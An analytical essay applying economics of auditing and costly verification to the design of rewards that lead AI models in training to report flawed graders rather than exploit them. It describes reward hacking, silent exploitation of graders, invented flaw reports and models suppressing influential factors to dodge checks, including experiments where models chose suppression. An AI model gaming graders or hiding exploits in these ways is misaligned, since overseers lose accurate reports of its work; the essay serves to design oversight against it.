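Competition authorities face a milder version of this problem when they offer reduced fines to cartel members who come forward. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) found that such programs make enforcement more effective but may also encourage collusion, because they lower the expected penalty for colluding. In the paper's model, the benefit outweighs the harm if the authority designs the policy well. Economists have also worried about firms that collude and apply for leniency every period, treating the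 reduced fine as a business expense. Those firms still pay a fine, whereas an AI model that collects R and keeps the pass it got by exploiting the grader faces no penalty, so the usual case for leniency doesn't cover it.

Canceling the exploited pass restores the right order, because an honest attempt followed by a report now earns p + R, while exploiting and reporting earns only R. It also lowers the reward needed. For an honest attempt with a report to earn at least as much as silent exploitation, R has to be at least E − p. In the example, that is 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the model can pass honestly 60% of the time, any positive reward is enough.

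This smaller reward wouldn't be enough to make a model confess after it has exploited the flaw. Staying silent then has an expected reward of E, so R, the reward for confessing, still has to be at least 0.6. The developer would be relying on training to favor episodes in which the model was honest from the start.

Adding the reward for a report to the score also gives the model a stronger motive to hunt for flaws. However small R is, a flawed task offers a higher reward than an equally difficult sound one. In the earlier hunting example, a model that always searches would earn 0.4 + 0.2R, so searching would be worthwhile whenever R exceeded 0.5. The threshold is 0.9 when the report replaces the attempt.

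The developer also has to know which passes to cancel. The cleanest method is to repair the grader and score the same submission again. Honest work then keeps its pass, exploits lose theirs, and correct work that the flawed grader rejected gets credit. A developer who can't wait for the repair could cancel the score of every episode that includes a report, but then the reward for the report again replaces the score for the attempt.

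### Rewarding only the report

Even when a report replaces the attempt, rewarding the report can also reinforce the exploit, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the model exploits a flaw, sees that it passed, withdraws the submission and files a report worth 1.1. If the training software applies that reward to the whole episode, it makes all of the model's text more probable, including the exploit. The LessWrong proposal addresses this by rewarding the whole episode when the model set out to find a bug, but only the writing of the report when the model came across the bug by accident.

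Biddulph replied to that proposal by suggesting that the two stages be completely separate. When the task ends, the developer asks the model to describe any exploits it knows of. A valid description earns a reward, but the reward applies only to the text written after the task. He describes this as almost identical to OpenAI's confession training, except that the developer also uses the confession to repair the grader.

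If the task score stays the same whatever the model writes afterward, the model doesn't lose a pass by reporting the flaw. In the reporting stage, it earns R for describing the flaw and 0 for saying nothing, so any positive R favors reporting, whatever the values of E and p. The 1 + R problem also disappears, because R never reinforces the exploit.

The developer still has to decide what to do with the task stage when the model has admitted to an exploit. Biddulph considers keeping the flawed grader's score or dropping that stage from training. He advises against punishing the model for that stage, since this might teach it to use an exploit and then somehow keep itself from reporting it.

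Suppose that four of eight attempts fail without exploiting the flaw, four pass by exploiting it, and two of those four later report it. There are no audits. The table shows how far the score for the task stage is above or below the group average.

| Treatment of the reported exploits | Silent exploits | Reported exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the score of 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Drop them from training | +0.67 | 0 |
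| Score them −1 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Punishing reported exploits creates the largest gap in reward between exploits that the model later reports and exploits that it doesn't. Anything in the task stage that makes a later confession less likely, such as reasoning that describes the exploit as a legitimate solution, will then tend to become more common. Letting the model keep the score removes the gap but trains the model to exploit. Dropping reported exploits from training is an imperfect compromise on these numbers. Unreported exploits still get a positive update and reported ones get none, so there is still some pressure toward silence, though less than with punishment.

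It isn't clear how far a model could act on that pressure. Biddulph points out that the model writing the report has the same weights and context as the model that did the task, so it may be hard for one to hide anything from the other. He thinks a model might convince itself that it hadn't really used an exploit, but that training in the reporting stage might remove this confusion. He also notes that a model has no incentive to do anything in the task stage if it sees a flaw and expects its episode to be dropped. Once the developer has repaired the grader, the model can return to the task and earn a normal score.

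The separate stage makes false reports more attractive on tasks with sound graders. When a report replaces the attempt, a model that invents a flaw gives up its probability p of passing, which discourages false reports at least on easy tasks. In Biddulph's version, the model already has its task score when it reports, so only checks and penalties can discourage it from inventing a flaw.

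## How often reports have to be checked

When a grader is sound, a model can attempt the task and receive an average reward of p, or invent a flaw and report it. Whether the model gets a higher average reward by inventing a flaw depends on q, the chance that someone checks the report. We assume for now that every check is correct.

### When an invented flaw stops paying

Suppose the developer pays unless refuted. A report then earns R unless a check shows that it is false, in which case it earns −K. An invented flaw escapes checking with probability 1 − q, so on average it earns

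(1 − q) × R + q × (−K) = R − q(R + K).

This is no more than p, the reward for an honest attempt, if

q ≥ (R − p)/(R + K).

The numerator is what a model gains by lying instead of working honestly when nobody checks. The denominator is what it loses if a check catches the lie, which is R plus the penalty K. A true report earns R whether or not it is checked, so R still has to be at least the larger of E and p. The table shows the lowest checking rate that makes false reports unprofitable.

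| Chance that an honest attempt passes | R = 1.1, K = 0 | R = 1.1, K = 1 | R = 1.1, K = 10 | R = 0.7, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| p = 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| p = 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |

Hard tasks need the most checking, because a model that would fail anyway gives up nothing by inventing a flaw in the grader. If the collection contains any tasks the model can't solve, a developer who checks all reports at the same rate therefore has to use the rate in the top row.

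At the $1.30 per task that the AI review by Zhang and colleagues cost, the checking needed for a million reports would cost about $680,000 with the smaller penalty (K = 1) and $129,000 with the larger one (K = 10).

If the developer checks too little, the model gains by lying only on the tasks it is least likely to pass. With R = 1.1, K = 1 and q = 0.3, an invented flaw earns 1.1 − 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.47 on average, so the model gains by lying only on tasks that it would pass less than 47% of the time.

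Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, found the same kind of split in a model of people applying for benefits, such as a US program that gives monthly cash only to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. Applicants make a false claim if their honest claim is worth less than the best lie, and otherwise tell the truth. The audit rate is the difference between the payment and the average value of a lie, divided by everything a caught applicant loses. Setting the value of a lie equal to p gives the bound on q.

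Das and colleagues also assume that applicants who are indifferent between honesty and lying do whatever is worse for the agency. An audit rate exactly at the bound is then too low, and in some cases there is no best rate, only rates that get closer and closer to the best result. For an AI model, a false report at the bound earns the same as an honest attempt, so training favors neither and which one the model learns is left to chance. A developer would therefore want to check somewhat more often than the bound. At q = 0.6, reporting an invented flaw on a hopeless task loses 0.16 on average.

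All this assumes that the model reports instead of attempting the task. If it can do both, or reports in a separate stage, the bound becomes R/(R + K) for every task, as it is for hopeless ones. But a separate stage works with any positive R, so R can be small. With R = 0.1 and K = 1, the developer has to check only one report in eleven.

In the LessWrong proposal, the model already knows its score when it decides whether to report, so p is either 1 or 0. With R = 1.1 and K = 1, the developer has to check 52% of reports that follow a fail but only 5% of those that follow a pass. The developer asks only for reports about scores that are too high, so the lower rate is mostly enough.

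Auditing silent episodes also slightly reduces the checking of reports, since it allows a smaller R. Suppose that K = 1 and that 200 of 1,000 episodes end in a true report. Without audits, R has to be about 1.1, and the developer checks about 105 reports. If audits catch a fifth of silent exploits, R can be 0.7, and the developer checks about 82. But to catch a fifth of the exploits, the developer has to audit at least a fifth of the 800 silent episodes, so it does at least 160 audits to avoid a little over 20 checks. Audits may still be worthwhile for keeping R below 1.

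### What to do with an unchecked report

A developer could instead reward a report with R only after a check confirms it, and give 0 if nobody checks. A report of an invented flaw then earns −qK on average, which is never more than an honest attempt earns, even if K is 0 and checks are rare.

But true reports usually go unrewarded too. A true report earns qR on average, so R must be at least E/q, or p/q if that is larger. If the developer checks one report in five and never audits silent episodes, R has to be at least 5. Under "pay unless refuted", the developer could do the same amount of checking and keep R at 1.1, but would need a penalty of 4.4.

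The model's incentive to hunt for flaws depends on the average reward for a true report, qR, so the larger reward doesn't by itself increase it, since 5 × 0.2 is still only 1. The larger reward does make training noisier. In the earlier group, seven of eight attempts exploit a flaw for 1 each and the eighth reports it. If R is 5.5, a true report earns 1.1 on average. Four times in five, nobody checks the report, so it earns nothing and the update pushes reporting down by 0.875. One time in five, a check confirms the report, the group's average reward is 12.5/8 = 1.56, and the update pushes reporting up by 3.94. The average push is +0.0875, the same as pay unless refuted gives every time with R = 1.1, even though most of the individual updates here discourage a true report.

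Under the pay-unless-refuted rule, chance affects the rewards for false reports instead of those for true ones. With q = 0.2 and K = 4.4, an invented flaw earns 1.1 with probability 0.8 and loses 4.4 with probability 0.2. This is better for honest reporting, but a model that rarely invents flaws may go a long time without being penalized.

An insurer has to either pay or refuse a claim, but a developer can leave an unchecked report out of the training update.

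| Rule | Unchecked report | True report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay unless refuted | R | R | R − q(R + K) on average |
| Pay on confirmation | 0 | qR on average | −qK on average |
| Leave unchecked reports out | No update | R if checked | −K if checked |

The last rule seems to combine the advantages of the other two. R doesn't have to grow as checks become rarer, true reports aren't penalized for going unchecked, and false reports are never rewarded. In the example with seven exploits, a checked report worth 1.1 gets a push of +0.0875. If nobody checks it, the seven remaining attempts all have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Reporting still improves, but at a fifth of the speed.

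The rule works less well when the other attempts have mixed results. Leaving a report out has the same direct effect on it as giving it the average score of the rest of the group, which may be well below the score for an exploit. For example, if few attempts exploit the flaw yet and the average is 0.3, then with q = 0.2 and R = 1.1 a true report counts for roughly 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.46, while an exploit counts for 1. Training then favors exploitation over reporting until the average reaches about 0.975. By that point nearly every attempt is an exploit, and the model may hardly report at all. Raising R shortens this phase, but removing it takes R = 5, the same reward that pay on confirmation needs.

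False reports can also benefit. Suppose a task has a sound grader, the other attempts average 0.5, and a model can tell that its own attempt is about to fail. Failing earns 0, while inventing a flaw counts for 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2K, which is better unless K is at least 2. A developer could avoid these distortions within a group by dropping all eight attempts whenever a report in the group goes unchecked, but that wastes the other attempts.

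### Debts and tax returns

Economists began studying costly checking to explain why a business usually owes its lender the same amount however well it does, when it could share its risk by owing more after a good year and less after a bad one. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) explained these fixed repayments by assuming that only the borrower sees its income and that showing it to anyone else is expensive.

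When nobody verifies the borrower's income, the repayment has to be a fixed amount, because otherwise the borrower would claim whichever income required the smallest payment. When someone does verify it, the borrower must pay less than that fixed amount in total, including the cost of verification, or they would never ask for verification. Townsend showed that the best contract of this kind requires verification of every income below some cutoff and none above it. This resembles a loan where the borrower either pays in full or defaults and has their accounts inspected, and also an insurance policy with a deductible, where customers don't claim for small losses.

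Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that the standard debt contract is the best contract that keeps a borrower honest. They also found that when costly bankruptcy is possible, businesses invest less than they would if lenders could see everything. A developer might similarly leave out tasks whose graders are too expensive to check, even if the model could learn from them.

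In this comparison, a report is like a declaration of default. The model asks to be excused from solving the task, and someone checks every such request (q = 1), so no penalty is necessary. The comparison fails when the model reports nothing. A lender has no reason to investigate a borrower who has paid in full, but a model that passes without reporting anything may have exploited the grader.

Townsend then showed that checking every claim can be wasteful. Suppose a business earns 150 in a good year and owes its lender 100, and earns 50 in a bad year and owes 40. If it admits to a good year, it keeps 50. If it falsely claims a bad year and nobody checks, it keeps 110. If a check exposes the lie, the lender takes everything. A business that cares only about its average result has no reason to lie as long as the chance of a check is at least 60/110, or about 55%. This is the bound on q with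 R = 110, p = 50 and K = 0, and checking at this rate lets the lender skip almost half of the checks.

Townsend's borrowers dislike risk, which can make the threat of losing everything more powerful. If their fear of ruin has no limit, the lender can bring the checking rate as close to zero as it likes. In theory, a developer can get the same effect by raising K. With R = 1.1 and K = 1,000, checking about one report in 900 would be enough if the model responded to average rewards, as the formula assumes.

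Random checks are also central to the economics of taxation. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied a collector who wants to take as much as possible from a person whose wealth only an audit can reveal. In the efficient schemes, richer people pay more, and people who report more wealth are less likely to be audited. The audits are generally random, and some people get money back after one.

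*The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, explains the reasoning behind Border and Sobel's audit scheme. Under an earlier proposal, the tax office would audit everyone who reports an income below a cutoff and nobody above it. People with high incomes would then report an income at the cutoff, and the tax office would audit only people who had no reason to lie. Under Border and Sobel's scheme, the tax office audits at random, fines people who lied and gives a rebate to those who told the truth, so that honest taxpayers would want an audit.

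A refund paid only after an audit confirms a report rewards only honest people. If a tax office instead lowers the bill of everyone who reports a low income, it also gives people with higher incomes a reason to lie. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, use this to show that the collector should first raise the refund for people whom an audit has shown to be truthful, and should give refunds without an audit only once the audited refund has reached its limit. They also show that efficient audits avoid randomness only when the payments are those of a debt contract, which is Townsend's original case.

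For graders, this result suggests paying more for a confirmed report than for an unchecked one. The rules "pay unless refuted" and "pay on confirmation" are then the two ends of a range. If true reports should earn 1.1 on average and K is 1, the checking rate needed for a hopeless task is 1.1 divided by the sum of K and the reward for a confirmed report.

| Confirmed report earns | Unchecked report earns | Checking rate needed |
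|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the second row, for example, a true report earns 0.725 × 0.38 + 0.275 × 3 = 1.1 on average, and a false one earns 0.725 × 0.38 − 0.275 × 1 = 0. The developer makes about half as many checks as under pay unless refuted, without increasing the penalty or the average reward. Economists who extended this work to redistribution and insurance also found that, under very general conditions, it is best to check some claims at random and reward people found to have told the truth.

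Border didn't expect rebates to become law. Caltech quotes his doubt that it would be fair to "throw the dice" and reward some honest people but not others. He also thought lawmakers would object to rewarding citizens for doing what they should do anyway. A developer has less reason to worry about either objection, but two equally good reports could still earn 3 and 0.38 by chance, and the model would have to learn from the average.

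### When the penalty has to be small

Large penalties for false reports are dangerous if models are sometimes penalized for honest mistakes. In Dearnaley's proposal, an occasional wrong report leads to another try at the task, so it is worth p. An invented flaw would then earn (1 − q)R + qp on average, which is more than p whenever R exceeds p and any reports go unchecked. His proposal therefore depends on AI judges looking at every report and on the penalty for models that are repeatedly wrong.

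Economists reach similar conclusions about situations where nobody can pay or fine anyone. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), a dean has one job opening to give to a department, and every department wants it. The dean can investigate a department's claim about the job's value at a cost, and can punish lying only by withholding the job. In the best scheme, the dean picks a favored department and a threshold in advance. If every other department's claimed value minus the cost of investigating it is below the threshold, the favored department gets the job and the dean investigates nobody. Otherwise, the dean investigates the department with the highest claim, which gets the job only if the claim holds up.

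A developer can reward any number of reports, so rewards in training aren't scarce in this way, but an engineer's time for repairs is. Suppose reports about several graders arrive on the same day, each with an estimate of how many training attempts the flaw will spoil. The engineer would check the largest estimate and repair that grader only if the check confirmed it. If all the estimates were too small to justify a check, the engineer would work on a grader chosen beforehand. Ben-Porath and colleagues found that the favored candidate is more likely to be one that is harder to investigate, so the grader chosen beforehand might be the one that takes longest to check.

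Above the threshold, this scheme is close to "pay on confirmation", since nobody wins without a successful check. It also fits the first column of the earlier table. If K is 0 and the model cannot pass honestly, "pay unless refuted" works only when q is 1.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, suppose instead that the organizer learns the truth only after awarding the prize, and can then take back only a fraction of it. A college might withdraw the rest of a scholarship from a student who turns out to be weak, but it can't recover the money already spent. If the college gave the scholarship to whoever claimed the most ability, every applicant would make the highest possible claim, and the college would do no better than choosing at random.

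To prevent this, the organizer has to give people with modest claims a reasonable chance of winning too. If the organizer can take back 40% of a liar's prize, the liar keeps 60%, so a person who honestly makes a modest claim needs at least 60% of the chance of winning that the highest claim would give them. The organizer can do this by limiting the chances of people who make high claims or by raising the chances of people who make modest ones.

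If a refuted report loses its reward but carries no further penalty (K = 0), a model that lies still keeps a fraction 1 − q of the reward R on average, where q is the share of reports checked. An honest attempt earns p on average, and this has to be at least as much as the liar gets, so R can be at most p/(1 − q). If the developer checks 40% of reports and p is 0.6, the limit is 0.6/0.6 = 1. If p is 0, no positive R works, and the developer has to check more reports, add a penalty, or give some reward for honest work that fails.

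Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how much checking such a floor saves. In their model, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can call some of them in for a supervised test. Every student can have a minimum grade without a check. A student who claims more is checked with probability (claim − minimum grade) / (claim + penalty). This is the same bound on q, with the claim in place of R and the minimum grade in place of p.

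If the minimum is 0.5 and the lowest grade for a liar is 0, the teacher tests 0.4/0.9 = 44% of students who claim 0.9. If the teacher can give liars a grade of −1, she tests only 21%. Raising the minimum reduces the number of tests but inflates the grades of weak students. Meir and colleagues proved that this family of schemes gives the best possible trade-off between the number of tests and grade inflation when tests are accurate, honesty is always a best choice and honest students never get less than they deserve. They included the last condition because people sometimes misreport by mistake or don't see why honesty is in their interest. A model early in training might well misreport for the same reasons.

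A developer could give 0.3 instead of 0 for a failed attempt. On a hopeless task with R = 1.1 and K = 1, the checking rate would fall from 52% to 38%. But the difference between a pass and a fail would shrink from 1 to 0.7, and a careless attempt would earn the 0.3 as easily as a serious one. Checking more of the reports on hard tasks seems better, at least where the developer has the resources.

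When the penalty is capped, checking costs are another reason to keep R low. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) models a regulator who relies on firms' reports, backed by random audits and a capped sanction. The more the regulator lets the firms' activities diverge, the more it has to spend on audits to keep the reports honest, so it allows less divergence when audits are expensive. For graders with K = 1, raising R from 1.1 to 2 raises the checking rate on hopeless tasks from 52% to 67%.

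Another way to deter false claims without a larger fine is to make them harder to support. A developer could require every report to include a wrong program that passes the tests, which software can run with little compute. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) warns that such requirements also burden honest people. In its model, people claim shares of an estate that is too small for everyone, and a court makes them support their claims with evidence. People claim honestly only if proving a true claim costs less than it gains and supporting a false one costs at least as much as it gains. If the court divides the estate in proportion to the claims, any cost of proving a true claim is enough to undermine truthful reporting.

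Some of a model's true reports would fail the requirement to include a working demonstration. If one true report in ten fails it and earns nothing, R has to rise from E to E/0.9 to compensate. That increase is small, and worth it if the requirement stops many false reports. The fault in the real moto test was that it rejected correct work. A wrong program that passes can't demonstrate that kind of fault, so reports of it would need different evidence.

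In the model by Das and colleagues, larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the agency. Their audits never mistake an honest claim for a false one, so honest applicants are never penalized. If checks are accurate, K likewise never falls on an AI model that reports honestly.

### Losing future opportunities instead of a fine

People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a lie by withholding later benefits. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, consider a planner who gives out one item in each round, such as time on a shared computer, to whoever claims to need it most. The planner can audit the winner afterward but can't take the item back or impose a fine, so the only penalty for someone caught lying is losing out in later rounds.

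If the planner audits winners at a fixed rate, reducing the harm from lies takes proportionally more audits. Dai and colleagues designed a scheme that adapts its audits to what has happened so far. It keeps the total harm below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the guaranteed limit on audits, whereas auditing at a fixed rate would multiply the number of audits by a thousand.

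Das and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from adapting audits to the claims received. Their result covers a single round and assumes that no one applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims. Neither result fits training exactly. Each attempt has little effect on the overall pattern, but the same model makes every attempt, and one update can change how it behaves on every task.

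One way to apply this to graders is to take away the option to report, but this punishment is weak when R is only slightly above E, which is otherwise a sensible place to set it. Suppose that one long episode contains many tasks, and that a model caught inventing a flaw can't report anything for the rest of it. When the model later meets a flawed grader, it can still exploit the flaw silently and earn E. With E = 1 and R = 1.1, it loses only 0.1 on each flawed task. If a fifth of tasks have a flaw, the average loss is 0.02 per task, so it would take 50 more tasks to equal a penalty of K = 1.

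Ending the episode is a stronger punishment. If ten tasks remain and the model would earn 0.5 on each, a refuted report loses it 5 in reward. The punishment weakens as fewer tasks remain, and it has little effect on a model that would fail them anyway. It also works only if training counts the lost rewards against the false report, which doesn't happen when each task is a separate episode with its own score.

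The developer could also use the history of reports to decide when to start checking. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, taxpayers start with low incomes and may later move permanently to high ones. The best policy begins random audits only after a taxpayer has reported low income for long enough. This delay suits taxes because a person who hid a raise last year still has the higher income this year, when an audit can find it. A model's reports usually concern different graders, so checking a later report doesn't show whether the earlier ones were true. If the developer left the early reports in a long episode unchecked, the model could invent flaws and collect R for each one.

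## Which episodes to check

Even if a developer has to check half of the reports on hard tasks, using the whole checking budget on reports would be a mistake, because a model could then avoid scrutiny by not reporting. Silent exploitation would also still earn the same reward as a full pass, so R would have to exceed 1.

Errors in checking make silence even more attractive. Suppose R = 1.1, K = 1, and the developer checks 52% of reports but wrongly refutes one in ten of the true reports it checks. A true report then earns 1.1 − 0.52 × 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.99 on average, slightly less than a silent exploit earns.

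### A game about explanations

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this incentive in a setting unrelated to graders. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question, called a factor, influenced its answer.

In the paper's example, a manager is hiring for a job that requires good qualifications and punctuality. One candidate, a 28-year-old White man, is on time and has three years' experience. The other, a 35-year-old Black woman, is five minutes late but has five years' experience. The model picks the man. It rates the job's requirements 0.9, the candidates' behavior 0.7, the wording of the question 0.3, the candidates' identity 0.1 and their qualifications 0.

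A verifier checks a factor by changing it and asking the question again. The factor's influence is the chance that such a change alters the answer. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" doesn't change the answer, so identity had no influence, but removing the need for punctuality does, so the requirements mattered. The verifier normally tries only three changes per factor, so its estimate is rough.

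A checked factor scores minus the squared difference between the model's rating and this estimate, and an unchecked factor scores 0. An honest rating therefore scores slightly below 0 whenever the estimate is off. If a factor's true influence is 0.5, an honest rating of 0.5 scores an average of −(0.5 × 0.5/3) = −0.083 when the verifier checks it.

The verifier announces the scoring and how it will choose factors to check, and the model then gives whichever ratings earn the most. If the chance of a check doesn't depend on the ratings, honest ratings earn the most, because noise adds the same amount to the loss whatever ratings the model gives, and any misstatement adds more.

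### Checks that follow the ratings

A verifier that can't check everything might concentrate on the factors the model rates as important. Suppose it has two checks for the hiring question and divides them in proportion to the ratings, which add up to 2. It then checks the requirements with probability 0.9, behavior with 0.7, the wording with 0.3 and identity with 0.1. It never checks the qualifications, because the model rated them 0.

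A model can therefore protect any factor by rating it 0. For a factor with an influence of 0.5, the model loses 0.083 each time the verifier checks an honest rating, but loses nothing by falsely rating the factor 0. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this suppression.

The researchers calculated which ratings would earn the highest score for an imaginary agent that cares only about its score, using influences measured in 4,000 answers from real models. The agent suppressed 36.9% of the factors and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. When the researchers changed the rules to reward longer reports, the agent exaggerated the same share of factors, 63.1%, and none of those had any influence. So the truthful ratings were probably nearly all zeros for factors that had no influence, which would mean the agent was hiding almost every factor that did.

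Some of the suppression may come from ties, though. If a factor always changes the answer, the estimate of its influence has no noise, so an honest rating of 1 scores the same as a false 0. In the hiring example, the two influential factors, the requirements and the wording, both have an influence of 1. The paper has a rational agent rate everything 0 there, but honest ratings would score equally well.

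The change that rewarded longer reports added a bonus for each reported factor that the verifier checked. It cut suppression to 0.4% but also rewarded exaggeration. With a bonus of 0.25, for example, an agent that rates an irrelevant factor 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.16 and a bonus of 0.25 when the verifier checks that factor. The agent in the paper rated irrelevant factors at about 0.39.

The repair that worked was to reserve part of the budget for checks chosen without regard to the ratings. With two checks, five factors and 10% of the budget in reserve, the verifier checks every factor with a probability of at least 0.1 × 2/5 = 4%, whatever ratings the model gives. The other 90% can still depend on the ratings, and the total number of checks stays the same. With this 10% reserve, the agent rated about 98% of factors truthfully. When no checks depended on the ratings, it rated all of them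 truthfully. Two other standard scoring rules gave almost the same results.

A 10% floor won't always be enough. The paper proves that honest ratings do better than rating everything 0 once the floor exceeds a threshold, which depends on how noisy the checks are. Suppose two of the five factors have an influence of 0.5 and the others have none. With a 10% floor, rating both 0 loses 2 × 0.04 × (0.5² + 0.083) = 0.027 on average. Rating them honestly raises each one's chance of a check from 0.04 to 0.94 and loses 2 × 0.94 × 0.083 = 0.157. Rating both 0 remains better until the floor reaches about 45%. The agent did so well with a 10% floor probably because most of the measured influences were close to 0 or 1.

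### What language models did

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They described one of the two checking rules to each model, told it to maximize its expected reward, and offered it a menu of ready-made ratings, including the truthful ones, all zeros and all high. When the menu also listed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always chose suppression if checks depended on the ratings and the truthful ratings if they didn't.

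This is weak evidence about incentives, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. When the researchers removed the numbers and left the description of the rule, the models chose the truthful ratings much less often, even under the rule that made honesty the best choice. The description of the proportional rule had practically revealed the loophole, since it described factors rated 0 as "essentially never audited".

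In a third test, the models played repeated rounds and saw their running score. Choosing which episodes to check based on the ratings led to more suppression and less accurate ratings. In 20-round runs with the two strongest models, this gap appeared early and persisted. The researchers treat this as a sign of the effect's direction, not its size. The models weren't trained on the scores, but a model in training wouldn't need to work out the rule, because updates favor whatever behavior scored higher.

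### From explanations to graders

In the explanation game, a model that hides a factor gains only by avoiding a noisy check. A model that hides a flaw in a grader also keeps its passing grade, so its incentive to hide is much stronger and remains even if every check is accurate. As in the explanation game, the chance of an examination must not fall to zero when the model reports nothing, but the game's 10% and 98% figures do not apply here.

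Suppose a developer has 1,000 episodes, 200 of which end in a report, and can examine only 200. Reserving 10% of the examinations for the 800 silent episodes allows 20 audits. Even if an audit always recognizes an exploit, a is only 20/800 = 0.025, and with L = 1 the value of silent exploitation falls from 1 to 0.95. Lowering it to 0.6 takes 160 audits, which leaves 40 checks for the 200 reports. With R = 0.7, the penalty for a refuted report must then be at least 2.8 to discourage false reports on hopeless tasks.

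Auditing is also harder than checking a report, because an auditor has to find the exploit without a report showing where to look. In the explanation game, by contrast, a hidden factor is as easy to check as any other.

The developer can save some audits by skipping silent episodes that failed, since exploitation earns 1 only if the attempt passes. If half of the 800 silent episodes failed, the same 20 audits would catch twice the share of successful exploits. Similarly, *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a system in which students grade each other's work, has teaching assistants check assignments at random by default but lets an instructor target high grades.

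Targeting audits is riskier when it relies on features the model can easily change. If auditors look only at patches with odd comments or long tables of numbers, training will favor exploits without them. Auditors should therefore choose some episodes at random from those that passed without a report, for the same reason that the verifier needed a minimum checking rate.

### When a check is good news

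Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, found that making checks depend on the report can save a good deal of work when students grade each other. Each student can read an assignment, which takes effort, or guess whether it is good or bad. A student earns a reward only if the mechanism checks the student's report against a teaching assistant's grade for the same assignment and the two agree. A check is therefore a chance to earn the reward, as it is for an honest report under "pay on confirmation".

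In one of the paper's examples, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. A lazy student who always answers "good" agrees with the assistant 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a diligent one. This difference is so small that, if every student is equally likely to be checked, the assistant has to check half of them to make diligence worthwhile.

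The better mechanism checks the rarer answer more often. The paper's formulas imply that it checks about 10% of students who answer "good" and 29% of those who answer "bad". A student who guesses "good" usually earns nothing because nobody checks the answer, and one who guesses "bad" usually earns nothing because the answer is wrong. Either guess earns 1.88 times the cost of effort on average, the same as honest work earns after subtracting that cost. When three students grade each assignment, an assistant has to grade 18% of assignments instead of 50%.

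To achieve these savings, the mechanism sometimes has to leave a student unchecked even though an assistant has already graded the assignment and checking would take no more work. Otherwise the student who answered "good" would get paid too often, and the total workload would rise. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that no other mechanism of this kind can require less work while making honesty each student's best choice whatever the others do.

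The two papers are compatible. In the explanation game, a check can only lower the model's score, so the model has an incentive to avoid checks. In peer grading, a student can earn a reward only by being checked, and the common answer still gets some checks. On a normal collection of tasks, silence is the common answer, so a developer can reasonably check silent episodes less often than reports, but should still check some. A larger reward for confirmed reports also gives an honest model an incentive to be checked, but it gives no such incentive to a model that has silently exploited a flaw.

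### Seeded tasks as cheap audits

A developer can avoid many audits by mixing in tasks whose graders it already knows to be sound or flawed. Similarly, *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023) describes mixing in assignments with known grades to replace or supplement spot checks on student graders.

On a seeded task with a sound grader, any report is false, so the developer can refute it without an investigation. On a seeded task with a flawed grader, software can test whether a pass without a report depended on the planted flaw. With the moto tests from earlier, for example, the developer could move the test that removes an existing permission out of the grader into a separate file and run it after the model has finished.

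Suppose that 5% of tasks have natural flaws and another 2% have planted ones that look the same. A model that exploits every flaw it finds will meet 50 natural flaws and 20 planted ones in 1,000 tasks. The chance that an exploit gets caught is

a = 2/(5 + 2) = 0.29.

With a penalty of L = 1 per caught exploit, the model earns 50 from the 50 uncaught exploits and loses 20 on the 20 caught ones, so the average reward per exploit is E = 30/70 = 0.43. A report worth 0.5 is then better than silent exploitation. Random audits would have to cover 29% of silent passes and recognize every exploit to lower E to the same value.

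Seeding works best when natural flaws are rare. If 20% of tasks had a natural flaw, the same planted 2% would catch only one exploit in 11, and E would be 0.82. If the developer repaired natural flaws until only 1% of tasks had one, a would rise to 0.67 and E would fall to −0.33. Repairing graders therefore makes the remaining flaws less attractive to exploit, as long as the planted flaws stay in place.

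Seeded tasks with sound graders reduce the checking of reports, but by less. In the same collection, 93% of tasks have sound graders. If seeded tasks make up 10 of those 93 percentage points, the developer catches 10/93 = 11% of invented flaws without having to check those reports. With R = 1.1 and K = 1, the checking rate needed for hopeless tasks falls from 52% to 47% of reports on unseeded tasks. Lowering R to 0.5, which the planted flaws make possible, reduces it to 25%.

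The tasks with sound graders should include very hard ones, where the model has the most to gain from inventing a flaw. Easy ones would mostly confirm that the model behaves well when honesty is rewarded.

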